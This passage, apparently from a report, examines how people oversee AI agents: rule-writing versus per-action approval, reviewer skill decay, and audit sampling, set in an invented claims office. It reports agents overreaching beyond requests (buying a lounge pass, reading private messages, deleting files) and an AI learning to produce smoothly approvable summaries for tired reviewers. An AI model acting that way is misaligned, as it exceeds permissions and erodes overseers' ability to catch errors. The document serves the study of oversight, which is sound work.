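Li and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to keep checking after launch. They show that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep to a fixed goal forever. They imagine a system that runs another program and switches goals if that program ever stops. To determine whether such a system will keep its goal, the algorithm would have to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. The result covers all possible systems over an unlimited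 future, so it doesn't rule out an insurer testing one narrow tool well enough for the next month.

The design is difficult in practice because it relies on a few people to foresee the kinds of claim that will arrive, put into words what an experienced adjuster recognises, judge the test results correctly and notice when the claims have changed. Reviewing requires less, since a reviewer may see that a particular letter is wrong without being able to state a general rule. Rule-writers who no longer decide claims may also lose the knowledge of cases that made them good at writing rules.

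### How much work supervision takes

Setting rules in advance uses reviewer capacity too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's report on its own staff, gives some idea of how much. It found that by August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees were turning to what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools for seeing what they do.

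Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, spent on meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein (2026) adds in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the share was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%. His examples of meta-work from the report include writing specifications for multi-agent jobs, building an agent to sort other agents' requests and having one agent review another's output.

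Employees could hardly have read every output instead. Hochstein notes that, at 250 words a minute, a person in marketing would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their agents, and a person in finance would need 43. A person in engineering and research would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Checking the output would take longer than reading it.

The 22% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure the share of working hours people spent on supervision. It also combines writing instructions beforehand with monitoring agents that are already running, and only the first is upstream work. The six-to-one ratio is also rough. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for employees and added up the running time of every agent and sub-agent, excluding waits of more than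 30 minutes. They acknowledge that a company that builds and adopts its own AI models isn't representative of most employers.

An insurer with one narrow tool would probably need much less supervision than Anthropic does, but it would still need some after launch. In the invented office, each revision of the rules requires a new test, which takes 30 hours if it finds no errors. The five reviewers have 150 usable hours a week, so a manager who revised the rules every week would spend a fifth of their time on testing.

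## What happened when the two designs were compared

Few experiments have given people the same work under both designs, which a fair comparison requires. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted an inbox, booked a ride to the airport and tidied up the trip plans. It attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the user's requests required. Yan calls the other seven overreach because nobody had asked for them. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

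One group allowed or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each one, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

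| Group | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved each action (34 people) | 60% | 40% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review (44 people) | 54% | 46% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules first (35 people) | 40% | 67% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required work go ahead.

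The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. People who wrote rules spent 12.9 seconds less than people who approved each action, even counting the time spent writing the rules, but the interval runs from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. Yan expects the saving to grow over more days, since people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules stopped so little

Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "do it automatically". The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "ask" rules sent 199 of these back to them for approval, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead did so because a rule-writer had just approved them.

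It's odd that rule-writers approved the same requests so much more often than people in the other groups did. Part of the reason could be that those most opposed to an action had already written "never" and so didn't get a prompt. That can't fully explain the gap, because when every "never" is counted as a refusal and every automatic action as an approval, the rule-writers still let 60% of overreach through, against 40% in the group that approved each action. Habituation to prompts is also an unlikely cause, because the rule-writers saw far fewer prompts than the people who approved each action, and only about one more than the automated-review group. Perhaps writing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study can't test this, but people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

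Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because the categories were very broad. A rule against sending information would stop the assistant from posting publicly about the trip, but also from answering a dinner invitation. Yan's figures imply that the six "never" rules on spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. The ten "never" rules on private information blocked 20 overreach actions and nothing that the user had asked for. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private information, though they couldn't have known in advance that a ban wouldn't block anything they had asked for.

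The experiment therefore mostly tests whether people are willing to commit in advance. It provides much less evidence about how well firm rules work, because people wrote so few of them. If the rule-writers in the invented claims office sent nearly every kind of claim to an adjuster, the result would be human-in-the-loop review with the added step of writing rules first.

The result may not carry over to such an office. Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. They considered two examples in each category before writing their rules, whereas a claims manager and a lawyer could test theirs on hundreds of past claims. The three groups also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

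An assistant can overreach without causing harm. In the group that approved each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some of them were probably glad it did.

Yan also added 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment had ended. The gap was 25.0 points among the people assigned at random, so the late additions didn't create it, but that comparison includes only 16 rule-writers. The analysis of why overreach got through was exploratory, and the study is a single-author preprint.

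### Narrower permissions

People might commit more readily to narrower rules. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) had 16 people supervise AI agents with two kinds of permission prompt. The usual kind offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Choosing "always allow" for an email tool let the agent send anything to anyone from then on. The other kind, from the researchers' own system, ConLeash, let people limit a lasting permission to one folder, for example, and prompted them again if the agent went outside it.

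People chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13% with the usual prompts. In three further tasks, before the agent started, they wrote prohibitions in their own words, such as a ban on sending a tax form to other people. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. The other three were too vague for it to interpret, such as "don't touch my photos".

This suggests that Yan's participants might have written more firm rules if the categories had been narrower. But the timing was different too. In the comparison between prompts, people granted a lasting permission while looking at a specific request, which is easier than imagining every request that might come later. The exact percentages don't mean much, because there were only 16 participants and the developers were testing their own system. Thirteen of the 16 said they normally use "always allow" just to get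 rid of prompts, so they may have been more careful in the study than they are at work.

The choice of permission also doesn't show how much harm people prevent. When an agent goes beyond a narrow permission, ConLeash prompts the person to decide what to do, and in Yan's study most of the overreach got through at that point.

### Approving a plan or checking each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared human judgement before an agent starts with human judgement while it works. In the study, 248 online participants did six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

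The agent got the right result in 54% of tasks with no human involvement, 53% when people checked the steps, 47% when they edited the plan and 56% when they did both. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The averages don't show some differences between tasks, which arose because people could correct only what they could see at the time. One plan combined two currency trades into a single step, so the agent skipped one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it did. In a travel task the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked the steps got the right result about 22% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who didn't. Most people missed the error, whether it was in the plan or in how the agent carried it out.

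Editing could also make a good plan worse. The agent set an alarm correctly 95% of the time when left alone, but 75% of the time when people had edited its plan and didn't check the steps.

The researchers conclude that involving people during execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. That conclusion may depend on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, and on a plan format that people could easily break. The more lasting problem is that flawed plans looked fine. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, roughly 80% to 97% trusted the three flawed ones. An adjuster who approves an agent's plan for a flood claim could make the same mistake and then wouldn't see the individual steps.

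In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in which people check an agent's work partway through a task. The 48 participants checked at intermediate points in some tasks and only at the end in others. Intermediate checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, because a person who finds an early mistake at the end may have to redo everything after it. Thirty-nine participants preferred intermediate checks. Both methods are forms of review, so the result helps with deciding when to review rather than whether to set rules first.

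### Firm rules in a hospital and in content moderation

A hospital trial that predates current AI gives a better idea of what firm rules can do. Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2004), in *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders*, studied 3,777 patients over 14 months. A computer identified patients in both groups who were eligible for flu and pneumococcal vaccines. In one group it reminded the doctor to order the vaccine, and in the other a standing order applied without waiting for the doctor. With standing orders, 42% of eligible patients got the flu vaccine and 51% the pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 30% and 31% with reminders.

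A reminder works much like one of Yan's "ask" rules, since it returns each case to a person. Here the standing order did better, probably because eligibility is easy to define and the main problem was busy doctors not acting. But the trial measured whether something useful happened, whereas Yan measured whether people stopped something unwanted. A standing order helps useful things happen by removing a step that people forget, but if the rule is wrong, it could make people less likely to stop an unwanted action.

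A content moderation study offers some evidence that ordinary people can write useful rules. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers chose keywords that marked where an AI model could be trusted to identify toxic comments. When the model acted only on comments containing those words, its flags were more often correct than when it worked alone. The combination also beat simple keyword rules without AI if the model had been trained on similar comments. The workers' rules still improved a model trained on different data, but simple keyword rules without AI did better.

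Unlike Yan's participants, these workers could search real comments and see what the model did with them before committing to a rule. But Lai and colleagues didn't include a group that reviewed every comment, so their experiment can't show which of the two designs works better.

### A trial that would settle more

A large insurer could test the designs on real work. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has 24 offices like the one described earlier, each with five reviewers and 1,200 drafts a day. It could assign eight offices at random to each of these designs for six months:

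- Reviewers check every draft before it goes out.
- Experienced adjusters write rules and test them on past claims, and the rules may escalate no more than 120 claims a day.
- Adjusters write and test rules in the same way, but may escalate as many claims as they like.

The limit of 120 is roughly what five people can decide properly with some time to spare, and it forces the adjusters to settle most claims in advance. The third group can escalate most kinds of claim, much as 31 of Yan's 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for at least three of their four rules. Comparing it with the second group would show how much harm reluctance to commit does. It makes sense to assign whole offices because colleagues share habits and rules. The hospital trial in *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue* did something similar, with four teams in each group.

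Every office should have the same staff hours, including the time for writing rules, and every reviewer should see the same information about a claim. Otherwise, what reviewers see could affect the results more than the design does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers. People approved 55% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave only a short description, 33% when it also showed the user's original restrictions and a log of the agent's steps, and 24% when it connected those steps into a statement of what the action would do. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory, but the overall drop from 55% to 24% is larger than the gap Yan found between designs.

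The main outcome should be errors in the letters that customers receive. Auditors who don't know which design an office uses would check a random sample and correct any mistakes they find. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates under two designs, the insurer needs about

letters per design = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On the catch curve assumed earlier, rushed reviewers let through 28 wrong letters a day, or 2.3%. Detecting a design that halves this rate would take about 2,000 letters per design, which is 200 hours of checking at six minutes each. The real number would be higher because letters from the same office tend to share the same faults. Adding offices would help more than adding letters.

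The insurer should also count the valid claims that each design delays, and decide beforehand how much delay it will accept. Yan set no such threshold for required actions, so couldn't claim that the three groups did equally well on them. A trial that covered only quiet weeks would make the rules look more effective than they are. Six months should be long enough for approvals to become routine and for something to change that the rules weren't written to handle, such as new policy wording or a bad storm.

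If the rule-writing offices with the escalation limit send fewer wrong letters than the offices that review everything, but the rule-writing offices without the limit don't, then firm rules work and the difficulty is getting people to write them. If both rule-writing groups do worse than the offices that review everything, the adjusters probably didn't foresee enough cases, and forcing them to write firm rules would only spread their mistakes faster.

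## Skill decay in reviewers and in rule-writers

A six-month trial would probably be too short to show whether people who supervise AI get worse at the work they supervise. Skill decay is the loss of an ability that a person no longer practises. It could affect both a reviewer who has stopped deciding claims herself and a senior adjuster who writes rules from memory of old cases.

### Bainbridge's argument

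In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer couldn't automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

When a machine does the routine work, the operator stops practising it. Her manual skills get clumsier, and her knowledge of the plant becomes harder to recall, since people retrieve most easily what they use often. When the machine fails, something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill than normal, but lack of practice has left her with less. She also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the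 process, which an operator who has to take over suddenly can't do.

Practice wouldn't solve everything. Bainbridge asks how a human monitor can tell which of a computer's decisions to accept when a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task. This is less of a problem for an insurer that uses AI for its speed, since an adjuster can still work out the right answer from the file.

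Supervisors may perform poorly for different reasons. An experienced person's skill may fade from disuse, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Bainbridge anticipated the second problem when she warned that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors wouldn't have the same skills. Others may still have the skill but use it less because an AI usually does the work. More practice should help in the first two cases, but someone who has only stopped looking carefully may not need training.

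### Colonoscopy after the AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish clinics that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

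Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimated effect.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They also did 47% of their procedures without AI in the later period. With that much practice, they are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas within a few months. If the AI caused the fall, they more likely searched less actively because they had got used to its help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

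The AI may not have been the cause, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists and may have changed the mix of patients they saw. The clinics whose detection rates fell most had started with the highest rates, so part of their fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure didn't fall.

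Detection in the later period was also only 25.3% with the AI on, below the unaided rate before it arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less vigilant. But something else could equally have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

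In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters that the study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

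A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
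| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate at the start. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, so the trial can't rule out a meaningful loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore be temporary, which fits the idea that doctors stop using a skill without losing it. But the AI didn't improve detection among the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and those may be the ones that a less attentive doctor misses. (The two studies don't come from rival camps,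 since Yuichi Mori is an author of both.)

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The doctors may have improved with experience over those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

### What airline pilots forgot

Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

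The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to steer) switched off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments, though they missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes.

They did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves, without the computer that normally handles navigation. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

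Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong when an altimeter lagged, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off.

The pilots noticed the problem but often didn't diagnose it in time. A claims reviewer needs similar skills. Even if she senses that a refusal is odd, she has to know which document would show whether it was right.

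Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. They describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues that is better evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had declined significantly.

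In Casner's study, pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Paying attention while a computer navigates may help pilots maintain the skill, or pilots who concentrate better may also navigate better.

### Learning the job with AI

Some of the best evidence on newcomers comes from programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with access to AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

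In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 0.89 out of 1 on a coding task, while 26 students without it scored 0.69. But 12 of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code afterwards, compared with one student in the other group. Someone who remembers none of her own program will probably find it harder to repair, although remembering code isn't the same as being able to write it.

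AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar difference between engineers who engaged with the AI's work and those who delegated to it. In both experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may have chosen the better way.

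Some of the harm may come from reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant that would give them answers on request for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group performed worse and persisted less than the group that had worked alone. People are unlikely to forget fractions over 12 problems. Some may have been less willing to work through a problem after having answers available, although the other group had also had more practice.

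Managers could easily miss the loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people working on logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when help was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse after the AI was removed. Predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone.

Not all of the evidence shows harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a study by Karny and colleagues that found an immediate benefit from AI but detected neither learning nor a loss of skill afterwards. The same paper reports that an analysis of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months linked AI use to higher homework marks but lower closed-book exam marks. The analysis covers a much longer period than the experiments, but it concerns schoolchildren and wasn't a randomised trial.

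### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a person supervising an AI agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces more than she can read. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. Over time she has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, so she gets worse at both. They argue that current agent designs make this worse because developers judge agents mostly by speed and completed tasks.

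They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that are even easier to approve. In the invented claims office, a reviewer who approves the wrong refusal for the burst pipe might help train the vendor's next model to wrongly refuse similar claims.

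They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to think oversight is difficult, but it doesn't establish that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Their evidence of lasting harm includes developers' self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI. The Norwegian trial also counts against a general rule. The evidence better supports the more cautious claim that people who hand over the thinking risk losing the ability to do it.

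They suggest remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have software ask a reviewer, before an important approval, what evidence would change her mind, or let her decide whether to see the AI's answer. Employers could schedule regular unaided work, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding sheer volume. They could also plant known errors and give a reviewer a break or retraining if she misses them. Mitchell and her co-authors don't test any of these remedies, and acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

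### What each design loses

A reviewer whose skill has decayed can still catch a misspelt name or a missing page. She is more likely to miss an error that looks reasonable, such as a refusal that cites a real exclusion meant for a different kind of leak. Reviewing may not teach her much either. Bainbridge holds that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on how well it works, and a reviewer who approves a draft may never find out whether she was right.

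Suppose the invented claims office has enough reviewers to read all 1,200 drafts. They are former adjusters who catch 80% of the 60 errors and wrongly reject 10% of the sound drafts. A fifth of the original team leaves each year. Their replacements, who have never decided a claim on their own, catch 39% of the errors and also wrongly reject 10% of the sound drafts. After five years, about 37 errors a day get through instead of 12. The share of drafts approved rises only from 86.5% to 88.6%, so a manager watching the approval rate would probably not notice the decline in review quality.

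Under human-before-the-loop design, the rule-writers may become less familiar with ordinary cases. If the software decides 1,080 of the day's claims by itself, adjusters decide the other 120 from scratch, which gives them better practice than approving drafts would. But these are mostly large payments, disputed exclusions and storm damage. After a few years, an adjuster may be excellent at those and have little idea how plumbers now describe an ordinary burst pipe, which she needs to know when she revises the criteria for automatic payment. She also marks the software's answers when the office tests it, so the same gap in her knowledge could cause an error in the rule and keep the test from exposing it.

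None of the studies above tested people who write rules, so this is an inference from how other skills fade. The problem could take years to appear, because the first rules draw on what people learned when they still decided every claim. Bainbridge observes that operators who get frequent alarms stay experienced, and that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most investment in training. By the same reasoning, if better software let the office cut its escalations from 120 a day to 12, its adjusters would get a tenth of the practice.

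Both designs also make it harder to train successors. Junior adjusters traditionally learn on easy claims, where mistakes do little harm and a senior colleague can explain them. A junior sees these claims with the answer already filled in under human-in-the-loop review, and may not see them at all under human-before-the-loop design. In the second case, her first claim could be one that the software wasn't allowed to decide.

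### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI switched off. At the Polish clinics, the AI was already off for almost half of the procedures, so if it did cause the fall in detection, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. But the clinics weren't trying to preserve skills, and deliberate practice with feedback might work better.

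What people practise also matters. Eleven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study practised at least sometimes with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The researchers doubt that this is enough to keep their instrument-scanning skills sharp, because the flight director still shows them how to steer. An adjuster who writes her own decision after reading the AI's summary has a similar problem, because the AI has already picked out the facts that matter. To practise picking them out herself, she should start from the original file.

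In the invented office, each of the five reviewers could spend one day in ten deciding claims this way. At 40 minutes a claim, a reviewer would finish nine in a day. The office would lose a tenth of its checking time, or 30 six-minute checks a day. A senior colleague could then compare the reviewer's decisions with the drafts the software would have sent. This would give the reviewer feedback and might also expose faults in the software.

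Practice on seeded errors takes less time. In the search experiments described earlier, bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, but a better result in an experiment isn't the same as keeping a professional skill for years. In the study of pilots, seven of the 16 said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

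An office that keeps planting the same error, such as an excess subtracted twice, may therefore teach reviewers to find only that error. Bainbridge notes that simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so she recommends using them to teach general strategies. She also warns against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the system. Planting errors only in separate training sessions, and telling reviewers about them, would avoid this loss of trust.

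Researchers have tested whether structured support makes AI less harmful to learners. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports a study by Sankaranarayanan that compared unrestricted AI with a version that gave people this support. Both groups were equally productive while building software, but 77% of the unrestricted group failed when they later had to maintain it without AI, compared with 39% of the supported group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a similar result from high-school mathematics, where unrestricted AI harmed students' later unaided work and a tutor with built-in support removed most of the harm.

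These are tests of teaching tools, but an apprenticeship also depends on real cases to learn from and somebody to correct mistakes. Organisations could have people learn the work without AI first. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and they showed no significant loss after using AI. The trial had no group that started with AI, so it can't show whether the earlier experience protected them.

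Another option is to test people without AI before giving them responsibility. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Overall, users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. According to the paper, this suggests that such contests select people who use AI alongside practice, so the contests may not change how anyone learns.

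An insurer could likewise require new adjusters to decide a few hundred ordinary claims unaided, and pass a test, before they review drafts or help write rules. At 40 minutes a claim, each adjuster would spend 200 hours on 300 claims, or more than six weeks at six usable hours a day. The software could do the same work almost instantly. The insurer would pay for all of the training, and a competitor could then hire the adjuster.

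## Dividing scarce reviewer time and testing whether review works

Trained reviewers are expensive, so an organisation that can't check everything should at least use their time where errors are likely. This combines the two designs, because people decide in advance which outputs a reviewer will see, and the reviewer then judges each of those before it takes effect.

Suppose the invented claims office gives each draft a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to contain an error. A large payment or a recent storm might raise the score. The five reviewers have time for 300 full checks a day, so they check the drafts with the highest scores, and the other 900 go out unread. If that quarter of the drafts contains 80% of the errors (another invented figure), reviewers see 48 of the day's 60 errors. They catch about 46 of them at the 95% catch rate assumed earlier for a six-minute check.

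Without a score, 300 full checks catch about 14 errors, and the office would need 16 reviewers to catch 46. Ranking might also keep reviewers more alert. Of the flagged drafts, 16% are wrong, compared with 5% of all drafts, and the search experiments suggest that people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

All of this depends on how well the score identifies drafts with errors. Under the assumed catch curve, a 1.5-minute look at every draft catches about 32 errors, so full checks of the flagged quarter catch more only if that quarter contains more than about 56% of the errors. To find out whether it does, the office would also have to check some unflagged drafts.

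### Why some checks have to be random

If reviewers open only flagged drafts, they won't see the errors in unflagged ones, and the score used for flagging will look good however many errors it misses. To avoid this, the invented office could use 30 of its 300 daily checks on drafts picked at random from the 900 unflagged ones. It would catch about four fewer errors a day. The loss would be smaller if the flagged drafts it skipped were those with the lowest scores.

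In a month of 20 working days, reviewers would check 600 unflagged drafts. At the invented rates, 12 of each day's 900 unflagged drafts are wrong, so the sample should contain about eight errors. If reviewers find eight, the estimated error rate is 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.6%, or between 5 and 23 errors a day in drafts that nobody would otherwise have read. Since the flagged drafts contain 48 errors a day, the quarter of drafts that the score flags would then contain between two-thirds and nine-tenths of all errors, which is above the 56% the office needs even at the low end.

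Eight errors are too few to show which kinds of claim the score handles badly, but even one error can reveal a fault that nobody thought to include in the score, such as an excess subtracted twice.

The sample matters most when the score stops working. Suppose the insurer changes its policy wording and the score becomes no better than chance. The 300 flagged drafts would then contain 15 errors instead of 48, so reviewers would correct about a third as many as before. A manager who saw only the corrections would probably conclude that the software had improved, even though more than twice as many errors were escaping review.

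With the random sample, the 150 unflagged drafts checked each week would contain seven or eight errors instead of the usual two. If the office investigates whenever a week's sample contains six or more, it has about a three in four chance of noticing this failure in the first week, and it gets a false alarm about one week in 60. These odds assume that reviewers spot every error in the sample. They may miss some if they know which drafts are low-risk, so the office should mix these drafts in with the flagged ones, unlabelled.

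### Experts with a queue

Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for the general problem of deciding when a system should act by itself and when it should pass a case to a person. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most earlier methods either ignore limits on people's capacity or learn who is good at what from old data instead of during the work itself.

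*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes both the queue and the learning in its model of an AI that answers questions and can send any of them to experts. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a case needs a higher chance of error to be worth an expert's time when the queue is long. In one version, once new cases stop arriving, the tenth case in the queue adds ten times the waiting penalty that the first does.

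The learning is harder because the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. A few lucky results can make one type of answer look more reliable than it is. The system then stops sending that type to experts, so it never gets the results that would correct the error. Saketos and colleagues address this by using an estimate of the AI's reliability that is close to the lowest the evidence so far allows. The system therefore sends many cases to experts at first and fewer as their answers come back.

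Reviewing a random sample does a similar job with less mathematics. It also keeps working if the AI gets worse later, whereas their model relies on the AI's accuracy at each confidence level staying the same.

The model also assumes that the experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models people whose accuracy changes as they work. One example reviewer starts the day at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70% as cases accumulate. The paper's system keeps each person's workload between an upper and a lower limit, and it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue. The tired reviewers were simulated, so the result shows that a system can use a known pattern of fatigue, but an employer would still have to find out what pattern its own reviewers follow.

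### Sorting by consequence

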